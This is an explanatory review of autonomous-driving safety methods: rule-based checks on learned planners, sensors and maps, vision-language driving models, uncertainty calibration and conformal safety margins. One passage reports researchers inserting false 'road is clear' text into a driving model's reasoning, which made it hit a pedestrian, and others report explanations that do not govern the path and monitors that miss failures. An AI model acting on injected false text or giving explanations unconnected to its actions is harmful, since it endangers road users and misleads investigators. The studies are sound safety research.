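*DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) applies rules both in training and at the output of DiffusionDrive, a strong end-to-end model that uses cameras and lidar. In training, it adds penalties for leaving the drivable area, coming too close to other road users and moving jerkily. During driving, the software takes the model's top-ranked path and creates variants that differ by about 5 percent in speed or heading, or by less than a metre sideways. It checks all these paths, plus the model's second- and third-ranked ones, against a map and the predicted positions of other road users, then picks the safest.

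Sural and Rajkumar tested DriveSafer on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores short driving plans for recorded scenes. A plan scores zero if the car would hit someone, leave the drivable area or go the wrong way, and they call each zero a catastrophic failure. The original model had 653 of these failures in 12,146 scenes, and DriveSafer had 340, a reduction of 48 percent.

Nearly all of the improvement came from staying on the road. Plans that left the drivable area fell from 448 to 154, while the score for avoiding collisions barely moved, from 98.2 to 98.3. This makes sense, because a map shows where the road ends, but the software has to predict where a pedestrian will be in three seconds. The result depends on an accurate map and on the car knowing its position to within a fraction of a lane. Sural and Rajkumar report only the combined effect, so it isn't clear whether the training penalties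 or the choice among variants helped more.

### When simple rules beat the networks

In 2023, the strongest evidence for rules came from nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. Its closed-loop scores run from 0 to 100 and combine safety, progress and comfort. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) found that a car-following formula more than twenty years old scored 76 to 77, while the best learned planner they tested scored 72 to 73.

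They then turned the formula into a better planner, PDM-Closed, which generates 15 candidate paths from five target speeds and three lane positions. It assumes that everyone else will keep their current velocity, simulates each candidate, and picks the one that scores best for safety, progress and comfort. If even that path leads to a collision within two seconds, it brakes. PDM-Closed scored 92 to 93, and a version with an added learned component won that year's nuPlan competition against 24 other teams.

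The test suited PDM-Closed, though. The simulator gave every planner a detailed map and the exact positions of other road users. PDM-Closed couldn't change lanes, but it chose paths with a formula very close to the one nuPlan uses for scoring. The simulated traffic also followed the same car-following formula as the planner. *nuPlan-R* (2025) reports that rule-based planners scored lower when learned, more realistic drivers replaced that traffic.

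Learned planners have since caught up. The later scores below come from *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) and *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026).

| Planner | How it decides | Score, replayed traffic | Score, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanCNN, best learned planner in the 2023 test | Learned | 73 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.8 | 92.1 |
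| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 89.9 | 82.8 |
| Diffusion Planner, refined | Learned, then rules | 94.3 | 92.9 |
| Gigaflow | Learned by self-play | Not reported | 93.8 |
| Mosaic | Learned and rule-based planners, with a shared check | 95.6 | 94.2 |

Gigaflow now beats PDM-Closed without any rules at the output, so the 2023 result no longer shows that rules are better than learning. The two rows for Diffusion Planner are more useful because they compare the same network with and without rules. The rules add ten points when the traffic reacts, though some of that gain may come from rules that resemble the benchmark's own scoring. The scale also has a low ceiling, since the human driver's actual path scores only about 94 in replayed traffic.

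Real planners have to work from imperfect perception. Look tested hand-written planners under that condition in a photorealistic simulator. He left the perception of UniAD, an end-to-end model from 2023, unchanged and replaced its learned planner with sixteen textbook ones in turn. Nine did better than the learned planner and seven did worse. The best one searches for a drivable path around stationary obstacles, then optimises the car's speed and steering over the next three seconds. It raised the score from 32.0 to 41.8 out of 100.

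The improvement was largest for the simplest hazards. UniAD's planner hit a stationary car in 31 of 80 scenarios, and the textbook planner in 13. Slower driving alone doesn't explain the improvement, which was largest in scenarios where the two planners drove at nearly the same speed. In 31 of the 182 runs in which UniAD's planner hit a car, the textbook planner finished the route using the same perception, so UniAD had detected enough to avoid those crashes but its planner used the information poorly.

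But UniAD is an old model, and a newer learned one, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios. The simulator also doesn't penalise driving in the oncoming lane, which makes it easier to steer around obstacles. The experiment is therefore better evidence that learned planners can miss obvious hazards than that textbook planners avoid them best.

### Checking every path

*Mosaic* is the most direct test of a validation layer. It is unrelated to MOSAIC, the method for selecting training data. Le Large and colleagues ran PDM-Closed alongside FlowDrive*, a learned planner with some rule-based processing. At each step, a shared check rejects any path that would cause a collision within two seconds if other road users kept their current velocity. A scoring formula then chooses between the paths that pass. If neither path passes, the car brakes in a straight line at 8 metres per second squared,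 close to the limit of tyre grip on a dry road.

Across 1,118 nuPlan scenarios, the combined system caused 40 collisions without the new check and 16 with it. Each planner alone caused 25 with its original, weaker check. With the new check, one caused 15 and the other 17. So the check produced the safety gain, while having two planners raised the driving score and reduced the number of emergency stops. At least one planner failed the check in 0.70 percent of time steps, but both failed together in only 0.12 percent, so when one proposed a dangerous path, the other usually had a usable one.

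The researchers inspected the 16 remaining collisions and attributed ten to the benchmark, which sometimes starts a car moments before an unavoidable crash or includes objects that were never there. In another two, the benchmark had assigned fault to the wrong car. The other four came from noisy perception data and the assumption of constant velocity. If the ten unavoidable collisions also happened without the check, the check reduced avoidable collisions by 80 percent, from 30 to 6.

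That is a large effect for a simple rule, but the whole test covers less than five hours of driving in selected situations, so it can't provide a crash rate for real roads. The collision count also doesn't measure how many of the rejected paths would have been harmless.

Le Large and colleagues also partly answer Elluswamy's complaint that nobody knows how to set the penalties in a hand-written planner. Their scoring formula gives a weight of 7 to the time before a possible collision, 5 to progress and 2 to comfort. When they halved or doubled the first two weights, the driving score changed by at most 0.33 points. The exact values hardly mattered, at least on this benchmark, probably because the formula gives clearly unsafe paths a zero before applying the weights.

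### Conflicting rules and dangerous stops

Rules written one at a time can contradict each other. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a rule that a car must speed up when another vehicle approaches fast from behind. If the vehicle ahead is braking, the car must speed up and slow down at the same time. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) avoids this by making each response a limit on acceleration. The car works out a limit for each nearby vehicle and obeys the strictest, which also satisfies the rest.

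This works because RSS leaves out demands that could clash, such as a demand to speed up. RSS doesn't settle conflicts such as whether to cross a solid centre line to pass a double-parked van. Such conflicts hardly arose in *TrafficSignBench*, where each drive targeted only one rule.

When no path passes the check, the car usually brakes, but this can be dangerous. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that brakes at 8 metres per second squared stops in 25 metres. A driver behind at the same speed who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 63 metres, and will hit the car unless the gap was at least 38 metres. The stop may still have prevented something worse if the check was right, but if the check reacted to a plastic bag, the stop caused the crash. Le Large and colleagues counted only collisions that the benchmark classed as the self-driving car's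 fault, so their figures may leave out some crashes of this kind.

A check that covers only the next two seconds can also act too late. If a car pulling out around the van and an oncoming bicycle are both travelling at 5 metres a second, the check can detect a collision only once they are within 20 metres of each other. It could approve the start of the manoeuvre and then stop the car in the cyclist's lane. Checking further ahead would prevent this, but predictions get worse the further ahead they go, so the check would also reject more safe paths.

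Caution didn't help either when other cars deliberately steered at the self-driving car. In Look's tests of these scenarios, the textbook planner did no better than UniAD's. In the cases where it did worst compared with UniAD's, UniAD's planner drove faster and had already passed by the time the other car arrived, while the textbook planner was still in the way. Few drivers try to ram other cars, but someone who drifts across the centre line creates much the same problem.

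Some designers use the learned policy as the fallback instead. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) describes a planner that normally follows PDM-Closed but hands control to a network trained by reinforcement learning when every rule-based path would lead to a crash, leave the road or make no progress. This should get the car past obstacles that leave PDM-Closed stuck. But it also puts the network in control when the rules have found no safe option, so the car is least protected in dangerous situations.

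### A checker that makes the same mistakes

Even the law against passing a stopped school bus can't help if neither the network nor its checker detects the bus. Driverless cars have broken this law often enough for regulators to investigate.

Look's experiment gives some idea of how common such shared failures could be. In 131 of the 182 runs (72 percent) in which UniAD's planner hit a car, the textbook planner, working from the same perception, hit one too. Some of those crashes may have been unavoidable and others may have come from separate errors by the two planners, so 72 percent is an upper limit on the share caused by perception. Look suggests repeating the test with the true positions of the other cars, which would separate the causes.

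Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recognised the problem in 2017. Their design requires at least two independent sensing subsystems, each able to detect any object. If each subsystem dangerously misses something once in 30,000 hours, and the misses are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 900 million hours. Each subsystem can be tested separately with tens of thousands of hours of recordings, instead of the billion hours needed to test the pair directly.

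The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the two subsystems miss things independently. If 1 percent of the misses have a shared cause that defeats both subsystems, such as low sun or an unusual vehicle that neither has trained on, both will fail about once in 3 million hours, which is 300 times as often as if their misses were independent. Two networks trained on the same recordings could easily share that many misses, even if they run on separate computers.

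Most developers, including Waymo, don't publish enough to show how independent their checks are. DriveSafer's check uses predictions from DriveSafer's own network, and *Mosaic*'s uses the same object data as its planners. None of these experiments compared a checker that had its own perception with one that didn't, so they can't show how many more crashes separate perception would prevent.

Separate sensors also solve only part of the problem. Radar might detect a cyclist whom the cameras missed in the glare, but PDM-Closed and the check in *Mosaic* both assume that other road users will keep their current velocity. When a driver suddenly turns across the car's path, both will locate that driver correctly but make the same wrong prediction about where the driver will go.

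## What extra sensors, maps and language models add

If glare hides a cyclist from a car's cameras, the car can't apply a rule about passing distance to protect that cyclist. Developers can give the car more information by adding lidar and radar, a detailed map, or a language model that interprets unusual scenes. Each addition requires money, upkeep or computing time. Waymo and Tesla disagree most openly about the extra sensors.

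### Cameras, lidar and radar

Cameras record colour and fine detail, so a car needs them to read signs and tell a red light from a green one. But a single camera doesn't measure distance. A network has to infer it from cues such as apparent size. If a camera has a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a person 1.7 metres tall who is d metres away appears

2,000 × 1.7 / d pixels high,

which is 68 pixels at 50 metres and 34 at 100. An error of one pixel changes the estimated distance by about 0.7 metres in the first case and 3 metres in the second. Mistaking a child for an adult does more damage. A 1.2-metre child who is 50 metres away would seem to be 71 metres away. Networks also use other cues, such as where a person's feet meet the road, so they can often correct such errors.

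Lidar measures distance by timing the return of a laser pulse. An echo from 50 metres away takes a third of a microsecond to return, whether it comes from a child or an adult. Lidar supplies its own light, so it works at night, but fog, spray and heavy rain scatter the pulses. It also can't detect the colour of a traffic light.

Radar uses radio waves, which pass through fog and rain much more easily than light does. It also measures speed directly, because an approaching object raises the frequency of the echo by 2vf/c, where v is the closing speed, f the radar's frequency and c the speed of light. For a 77-gigahertz radar and a closing speed of 10 metres a second, the shift is about 5,100 hertz. But radar gives only a coarse outline of an object, and a cyclist crossing at a right angle produces almost no shift.

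Waymo uses all three and calls multiple types of sensor "indispensable". According to Axios, Waymo found when training its models that visibility was far better with all the sensors than with one or more removed. Removing sensors is the right way to test what they add, but Waymo gave no figures, and better visibility doesn't necessarily mean fewer crashes.

Public benchmarks can't settle the question either. Bench2Drive tests driving models on 220 short simulated routes in varied weather. In the published results that Zhang and colleagues collected, two systems with cameras and lidar scored 62 and 64, while several camera-only systems scored 78 or more. This suggests that other design choices can matter more than lidar, at least in a simulator, where rain and glare may not obscure the view as they do on a real road. It doesn't show that lidar made driving worse, because the systems also differ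 in age and design. Some benchmarks don't include lidar. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes a small driving network that can use lidar, but its developers left it out because some of their six benchmarks don't provide any.

Tesla maintains that cameras are enough. Elon Musk has long argued that people drive with their eyes, so a car with cameras and a good enough neural network can also drive, and lidar is an unnecessary expense. He also argues that when sensors give conflicting readings, the system has to choose which to use and may choose wrongly. Because cameras are cheap, Tesla can put them on every car it sells and collect driving data from all of them.

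Human driving does show that it is possible to drive by sight, but people also crash in fog and darkness, and a driverless car should do better. A camera-only car can compensate for poor visibility by slowing down. Suppose that fog limits its view to 50 metres on a wet road, where it brakes at 4 metres per second squared after a delay of half a second. To stop within the distance it can see, its speed v must satisfy

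0.5v + v²/8 ≤ 50,

which gives a limit of about 18 metres a second, or 65 kilometres an hour. If radar could reliably detect a stopped car 150 metres away, the limit would be about 118. Here, going without radar costs the car speed but need not cost it safety, provided that it can tell how far it can see. Glare is more difficult because it can hide one cyclist while the rest of the view stays clear.

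### A detailed map as prior knowledge

A detailed map records lanes, kerbs, stop lines and traffic lights before the car arrives. Waymo calls its maps a "prior", a starting estimate that the sensors can confirm or correct. Maps are most useful where the sensors are weak, for example when snow covers a stop line or a lane bends out of sight beyond a crest. Waymo says knowing the permanent layout also leaves more computing power for temporary changes, such as detours. In a new city, maps speed up validation, so the company can offer driverless rides from the first trip.

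Roads change, and a strong prior can outweigh good evidence. Suppose roadworks close one in 1,000 mapped lanes on a given day, so the odds that a lane is open start at 999 to 1. The cameras then detect a pattern of cones that is 100 times more likely if the lane is closed. The odds become

999 / 100 ≈ 10 to 1

in favour of the lane being open. A system that simply chose the more likely layout would drive into the roadworks. A better one would slow down, because a 1-in-11 chance of driving into a closed lane is far too high. Waymo says it updates its maps continuously and treats them as one input among several, but gives no figures for how often they are wrong or what its cars do then.

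Tesla and Wayve show that a car can get around without depending on a map this detailed. Both still do much of their driving under supervision, so their experience doesn't show how many failures such a map would prevent. The DriveSafer experiment gives some indication, because a map-based check combined with training penalties reduced the number of plans that left the drivable area by about two-thirds.

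Even a simple navigation route helps a network predict what a human driver will do. In *Alpamayo-R1* (NVIDIA, 2025), adding a route to versions of a driving model reduced the error in the predicted path by 14 to 17 percent. Much of this improvement probably comes from knowing which way the driver intends to turn at a junction, which is little help in avoiding a crash there.

A network can also follow a route too closely. KE:SAI gives its network points 40, 60 and 80 metres ahead on the intended route. Networks trained with such points tend to steer towards them even when a point lies off the road, because following a point is easier than interpreting the image. KE:SAI therefore trains the network to drive without the points first. It then adds them but removes each one 91 percent of the time, so three-quarters of the training examples contain none. A similar method might keep a network from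 relying on an outdated map, though KE:SAI tested only route points.

### Hand signals and burning cars

When a police officer waves cars into the oncoming lane to get around a crash, a perception system might list the officer as a stationary pedestrian, which is correct but omits the instruction to change lanes. A vision-language model has been trained on a vast range of images and text, so it may recognise the uniform and the gesture and infer where the officer is directing the car. Waymo uses its vision-language model to interpret such signals, as well as to recognise the danger of a burning car. The company has not said how often the model's output prevents a mistake.

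These models generate text one token at a time, so longer explanations take longer. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, describes lengthy reasoning as too slow for real-time driving, as Waymo does.

Short reasoning is more practical. NVIDIA reports that Alpamayo-R1 had a delay of 99 milliseconds in road tests. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 1.4 metres in that time. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) describes a newer model, Alpamayo 2 Edge, which has 2 billion parameters and generates reasoning only when a scene requires it. On NVIDIA's in-car computer, it takes 160 to 190 milliseconds to turn camera images into a path.

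A language model that produces short outputs may not be the main cause of delay. Zhang and colleagues timed ORION, a driving model that uses language, on a desktop graphics card. Each step took 251 milliseconds, including 166 for perception and 80 for the language decision.

Developers can also run the language model separately from the controller that plans the car's path. In *DriveMind* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the language model updates its interpretation about twice a second, and the controller plans a path about ten times a second using the latest interpretation. At 50 kilometres an hour, the car travels about 7 metres between interpretations. This update rate is acceptable for an officer's signal, which usually lasts several seconds, but too slow for a child who runs into the road.

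### What reasoning added to Alpamayo

Alpamayo-R1 takes in the car's recent motion and video from several cameras. It writes a short explanation linking a driving decision to its cause, such as slowing for a pedestrian entering a crosswalk. A second network then uses the images and the explanation to generate a path of 64 points covering about six seconds.

NVIDIA trained the model on examples of such explanations, then used reinforcement learning with three rewards. One came from a large reasoning model that graded the explanation, one from a simple check that the path matched the manoeuvre in the explanation, and one from the quality of the path.

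*Alpamayo-R1* reports that, in closed-loop simulation, its model left the road 35 percent less often and had 25 percent fewer close encounters than a version that produced only paths. The open-loop results help to show where some of the improvement came from. The table gives the average error over six seconds for a version with 0.5 billion parameters.

| What the model learned to produce | Ordinary test, no route | Ordinary test, with route | Difficult scenes, with route |
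|---|---|---|---|
| A path | 0.971 m | 0.834 m | 0.994 m |
| A manoeuvre label and a path | 0.988 m | 0.821 m | 0.928 m |
| An explanation and a path | 0.955 m | 0.794 m | 0.868 m |

On difficult scenes, explanations reduced the error by 13 percent, but a plain manoeuvre label without a reason achieved about half of that reduction. Explanations helped less on the ordinary test, which fits the idea that reasoning helps most in unusual situations. However, the model proposed six paths for each scene, and the error was measured only on the one closest to the human driver's. A car has to pick one path, and the score doesn't show whether it would pick that one.

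Alpamayo 2 Edge offers no clearer evidence that reasoning improves driving. NVIDIA reports that the model's closed-loop driving improved by 48.9 percent, but this came from adding closed-loop reinforcement learning, which can also improve models that don't generate text.

Other systems drive well without language. KE:SAI reports that its network beat Alpamayo 1 (the released version of Alpamayo-R1) and its successor, Alpamayo 1.5, in NVIDIA's own simulator. KE:SAI's network has 68 million parameters, no language model and a single front camera, and it trained in under a day on about 1,800 hours of driving. Alpamayo 1 has about 10 billion parameters and trained on 80,000 hours. KE:SAI's training data included about seven hours of scenes from the simulator, which may have given its network an advantage. The result still shows that a developer can match these models in simulation without reasoning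 text, but it isn't evidence about scenes such as the officer at the crash.

*Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), another survey, finds clear benefits from language on Bench2Drive, but the scores support the more modest conclusion that a better language model seems to help ORION, while other methods can achieve a similar driving score. ORION scored 77.7 and completed 55 percent of routes successfully with a 7-billion-parameter language model, compared with 72.9 and 46 percent with a different model of 0.5 billion parameters. PGS, a camera-only system with no language model, scored 78.1 and completed 49 percent.

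Training a language model to drive can also damage the knowledge that made it useful. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on which things in a scene affected the car and what would happen if those things changed. Cosmos-Reason-2, a general model, answered 70.6 percent correctly. Alpamayo 1.5, which the researchers treat as a driving version of that model, answered 36.9 percent correctly, below the 45.8 percent expected from guessing. The researchers counted answers they couldn't parse as wrong, so part of the drop may come from not following the answer format. Across the 13 models, accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with accuracy in predicting the car's path.

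### Whether the explanation determines the path

*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* points out that in some designs, a network produces the text and the path from the same visual information, and the path doesn't depend on the text. The two can still agree, so to detect this, researchers have to change the text while keeping the images the same and measure whether the path changes.

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) altered the reasoning of four models and measured how much the driving path changed. For example, they replaced a reason for nudging right with one for nudging left, or reversed a decision to stop. They subtracted the effect of harmless rewording, then compared the remaining change in the path with the change caused by blanking the cameras.

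In Alpamayo 1.5, changing the meaning of the text had 14 to 19 percent as much effect as blanking the cameras. In ORION and another model, AutoVLA, changing the meaning had about 3 percent as much effect as blanking the cameras on average, while deleting the text or replacing it with filler had about 16 percent. Those two models depended more on having some text than on what it meant.

The researchers also checked whether a model's planned path ended on the left or right when its text announced a move to that side. AutoVLA's did in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset. Alpamayo 1.5's did in 71 of 155, slightly worse than chance. The test may understate Alpamayo's consistency, since a car that nudges left around a truck can be back in the middle of its lane by the end of the path. It may also overstate AutoVLA's, because that model receives driving instructions that could determine both its text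 and its path.

The text explanations did better when objects were erased from the images. Once the truck or pedestrian that a model had given as its reason was gone, the new explanation no longer mentioned it. But the path didn't always match the new explanation. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5's explanation changed from a nudge to the right to a nudge to the left, but its path stayed almost the same.

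In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave ORION an explanation that had once accompanied braking, and its planned path shortened by an average of 0.44 metres. The same words shuffled into nonsense shortened the path by 0.43 metres, and the single word "depicts", repeated, shortened it by 0.85 metres. ORION's explanations usually agreed with its driving, but their meaning didn't control it.

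In the same study, Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning of inserted text. On an empty road, text about a car ahead slowed it so much that within six seconds it was 20 metres behind where it would normally be. The researchers then put a pedestrian near the kerb and repeatedly inserted text saying the road was clear. Alpamayo hit the pedestrian in all four trials, although it had always stopped without the text. With the pedestrian in the middle of the lane, it crashed in three of four trials. With a stopped car blocking the lane, the false text had no effect.

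The simulator's images were unlike Alpamayo's training data, which probably made the model rely more on text, so Nguyen and colleagues treat the sizes of these effects as upper limits. In one real scene, Chembu and colleagues found that contradictory explanations didn't change Alpamayo 1.5's path. Manalu and colleagues' results deserve the most weight because they cover 349 real driving events in the format Alpamayo was built for. They suggest that the explanation influences the path, but much less than the images do.

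A language model's explanations are hard to use as safety evidence. If the text controls the car, a false statement can cause a crash; otherwise, investigators can't rely on the text to explain why a crash happened. A validation layer could limit the damage from false text, but it would have to detect pedestrians without relying on that text.

Developers can strengthen the connection between a model's text and its driving. In Nguyen and colleagues' open-loop tests, Alpamayo 1.5, which was trained with reinforcement learning to align the two, responded to changed text three to five times as strongly as Alpamayo-R1. Zhang and colleagues' training with alternative decisions, described earlier, reduced how often the planned path disagreed with the stated decision to 1.8 percent of frames. The car's actual motion still differed from the stated decision in 52 percent of frames, because the model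 kept replanning.

A decision can also match the path even when the reason given for it is false. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) had a person compare explanations from Alpamayo models in 200 scenes, before and after reinforcement learning. The paths often improved even when the explanations stayed the same or got worse. The researchers then trained a critic to check each link from the image to the scene description, the justification, the decision and the path. A model trained with this critic was 1.6 times as responsive as a leading model to rare events that the researchers had edited into images. This result is promising, but they also show that even a perfectly consistent explanation may have played no part in choosing the path.

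### What more context can't fix

No sensor can measure whether a pedestrian waiting at the kerb is about to cross. Shi and colleagues' system therefore keeps several explanations of a scene, each with a weight. If the pedestrian steps towards the road, the weight on "about to cross" rises. Adding this method raised the system's Bench2Drive score from 68.5 to 81.4, and its success rate in giving way from 30 to 70 percent.

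The comparison system interpreted each moment separately, so some of the gain may come just from having a memory. The car also progressed more slowly relative to other traffic, which may have helped. The weights aren't calibrated probabilities, but the experiment shows that a system can drive better by waiting for more evidence before settling on one explanation.

Extra information can even make driving worse. KE:SAI describes a "copycat problem" in networks that receive the car's current speed. Most recorded driving is steady, so a network can predict the next few seconds quite well by treating the current speed as constant. It then brakes too late when the car ahead slows down, even though the camera shows that car clearly. KE:SAI's remedy is to withhold the speed until the network has learned to interpret images.

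More context is therefore most useful when the car lacks a fact it needs. Radar can reveal a stopped car in fog, a map can show a hidden bend, and a language model may interpret an officer's signal. More context helps much less when the fact is already available but the planner doesn't use it. In Look's experiment, a textbook planner using UniAD's own perception avoided some of UniAD's crashes, so another sensor would probably not have prevented them.

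## Whether a driving model can know when it is unsure

When a planner fails to respond to a visible hazard, the car may still avoid a crash if another part of the system detects that the plan is unreliable and slows the car down. Wayve relies on a similar idea, since it wants its network to drive more cautiously in situations it can't predict. Both approaches require the system to estimate its own uncertainty accurately.

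Suppose a pedestrian is standing beside a double-parked van. Some people in that position step into the road and others wait, so even a perfect model could only give a probability. Engineers call this aleatoric uncertainty, and more data won't remove it. If the van is instead lying on its side, and the training recordings contain no overturned vans, the uncertainty comes from a gap in the training data. This is epistemic uncertainty, which more data can reduce.

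A driving model can be uncertain both because the world is partly random and because the model hasn't learned enough about its current conditions. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (Marques and Berenson, 2026) gives the example of a motion model tuned for normal roads and then used on ice. Wheel slip is partly random, and the model also underestimates how much the car's motion will vary. A network can learn from its recordings that pedestrians are unpredictable, but it can't learn from them how wrong it will be about something they don't contain.

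### Stated confidence and actual frequency

To check whether a model is calibrated, engineers group the cases in which it gave about the same probability, then count how often it was right. The table uses invented numbers for a model that estimates whether the oncoming lane is clear.

| Stated chance that the lane is clear | Cases | Lane was clear | Actual frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1,000 | 700 | 70% |
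| 90% | 1,000 | 880 | 88% |
| 99% | 1,000 | 960 | 96% |
| 99.9% | 10,000 | 9,900 | 99% |

This model is well calibrated at 70 percent and overconfident above that. In the last row, its stated chance of a clear lane is off by less than one percentage point, but the lane was blocked 100 times instead of the expected 10. A car that pulled out whenever the stated chance reached 99.9 percent would take ten times the risk its designers intended.

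Deep learning models in robotics often have poorly calibrated confidence, according to *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2025). Engineers can rescale the probabilities to match a set of recordings, but this does not guarantee that they will be well calibrated on new drives.

Very small probabilities are the hardest to check. In the earlier scoring example, the car should pass the van only if the chance of a collision is below 0.6 in a million. At that rate, engineers would need about 17 million passes to observe ten collisions.

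A calibrated model can also be useless. If the oncoming lane is clear 80 percent of the time, a model that always gives 80 percent is perfectly calibrated, but it can't help a car decide when to go. To be useful, the model also has to give lower probabilities when the lane turns out not to be clear.

### Disagreement and unfamiliar scenes

One way to detect scenes that a driving model has not learned to handle is to train several networks for the same task and compare their outputs. The networks in such an ensemble usually agree on familiar scenes and are more likely to disagree on unfamiliar ones. Kumar and colleagues say ensembles give better-calibrated estimates but require a lot of computing power, which is scarce in a car. Networks trained on the same recordings can also make the same mistake.

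Out-of-distribution detection instead measures how much a scene differs from the training data. Engineers typically record a network's internal signals during training, fit a statistical model to them, and flag new scenes whose signals are improbable under that model.

In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) tested whether such flags predict bad driving plans. They ran VAD, an end-to-end planner, on 5,119 recorded moments. They counted a plan as a failure if it strayed more than 2 metres on average from the human driver's path over three seconds, or if it would have caused a collision that the human avoided. By this measure, VAD failed 31 percent of the time.

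Each detector's score is the probability that it ranks a random failure as riskier than a random success, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Detectors of unusual scenes scored 0.50 and 0.53. Such detectors can miss ordinary but difficult scenes, such as a turn across traffic, and flag unusual but easy ones, such as an empty road with a pink lorry parked beside it. The test scenes also came from the same dataset as the training scenes, so few of them are likely to have been very unusual. These detectors might work better on scenes unlike the training data, such as a flooded road.

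A small network trained on examples of VAD's failures did much better. It scored 0.84 using VAD's internal signals, and 0.90 using only the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path. If the car treated the fifth of moments that the network rated riskiest as unsafe, it would catch about 57 percent of failures, and the failure rate in the remaining moments would be 17 percent, compared with 31 percent overall.

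Even these scores overstate how well the monitor works. VAD's plans pointed in the wrong direction far more often on turns than on straight roads, so a monitor could do well just by recognising turns. When tested only on sharp curves, every monitor was close to chance at predicting these errors. The monitors also scored only about 0.70 at predicting whether a plan would come within a metre of another road user, which matters more for safety than differing from the human driver. A monitor trained on past failures also needs examples of them, which are scarcest in the long tail.

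### From past errors to a safety margin

Conformal prediction doesn't require the network to estimate its own uncertainty. It uses the network's past errors to calculate a margin. For clearance from other road users, it works like this:

1. On each of n past drives, record the largest amount by which the system overestimated its clearance. This is the drive's score.
2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
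3. Choose α, the share of new drives on which the margin may be too small.
4. Take the k-th smallest score, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up.
5. Subtract that score from every clearance the system predicts on new drives.

With 999 past drives and α = 0.01, k is 1,000 × 0.99 = 990. If the 990th smallest score is 0.8 metres and the system predicts a clearance of 2 metres from a cyclist, the car should count on only 1.2 metres. On 99 percent of new drives, the true clearance will never fall more than 0.8 metres below the predicted clearance.

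The proof only requires counting. If the new drive is of the same kind as the 999 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. In 990 of those places, it is no larger than the 990th old score. This holds for any network, even one that predicts poorly, although a poor network produces large scores and therefore a wide margin.

The limit is the amount of data. There is no score beyond the largest, so k can't exceed n, which requires

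n ≥ 1/α − 1.

A guarantee of one miss in a million drives needs at least 999,999 comparable drives. With exactly that many, the margin is the largest error among them. With fewer, the method returns an infinite margin, and the car can't go anywhere. A miss doesn't always mean a crash, because the true clearance can be smaller than the predicted clearance minus the margin and still be positive. A developer could therefore accept a higher rate of misses than of crashes, but would need other evidence of how often a miss leads to a crash.

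### What the average hides

A 1 percent miss rate can also conceal a serious weakness. If wet nights make up 5 percent of driving and the margin fails on 20 percent of them, the overall miss rate is

0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01,

provided that it never fails at any other time. The guarantee holds, but the car is dangerous on one wet night in five.

In *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured a similar effect on nuScenes, a set of recorded drives in Boston and Singapore. They predicted where vehicles would be in six seconds by assuming constant speed and direction, and set a margin to cover 90 percent of errors. When they calibrated the margin on vehicles driving straight and tested it on turning ones, coverage fell to 66.9 percent. Errors in the two cities were nearly the same size, so a developer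 who calibrated the margin in Boston and tested it only in Singapore would have seen little change in coverage and missed the problem.

The margins were also very wide. The circles needed a radius of 24 metres to cover 90 percent of all the vehicles, and a car that had to stay out of every circle could hardly move in city traffic. Most of that width comes from the crude prediction method and the long horizon. In one example, the margin was only about a metre at a horizon of half a second.

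The standard guarantee also holds only on average across possible sets of calibration drives, so a particular set can fall short. Long and colleagues drew 1,000 calibration sets, and only 55 percent of the sets gave a margin that covered 90 percent of vehicles. In the example with 999 drives, about one calibration set in 20 would give a true miss rate above 1.6 percent instead of the promised 1 percent. Engineers can correct for this by choosing a slightly higher-ranked score. Doing so increased the radius from 24 metres to between 25 and 27.

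Engineers can protect against a weakness on wet nights by calibrating each type of situation separately. A 1 percent guarantee then needs at least 99 drives of each type, or 99,000 drives for 1,000 types. Engineers can't keep dividing situations into narrower types until each scene has its own guarantee. Mathematicians have proved that, without further assumptions, a finite dataset can support such a guarantee only with a margin too wide to be useful.

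Marques and Berenson group situations by what the camera detects and by the vehicle's speed and control inputs. A car that had driven on icy roads could then widen its margin on a new road that looked icy. So far, they have tested this only on a simple simulated vehicle.

None of these margins helps with an object the system failed to detect. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that some methods guarantee the accuracy of the boxes drawn around detected objects but ignore missed ones.

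### Certifying clearance

*Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (Chang and Ahmed, 2026) avoids part of that problem by comparing predicted clearance with the clearance from every road user in the recording, including those the predictor left out. An omission therefore makes the score worse and the margin wider, but only if the recording contains the omitted road user.

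They treat a whole drive as one example, because consecutive moments are so alike that 1,000 moments from one drive don't count as 1,000 independent tests. In their experiment, though, each drive supplied only one four-second plan. They used 300 drives from nuPlan, 100 each from Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, half for calibration and half for testing. PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner described earlier, proposed paths for each drive, and their software chose one. They certified the path if its predicted clearance minus the margin was zero or more.

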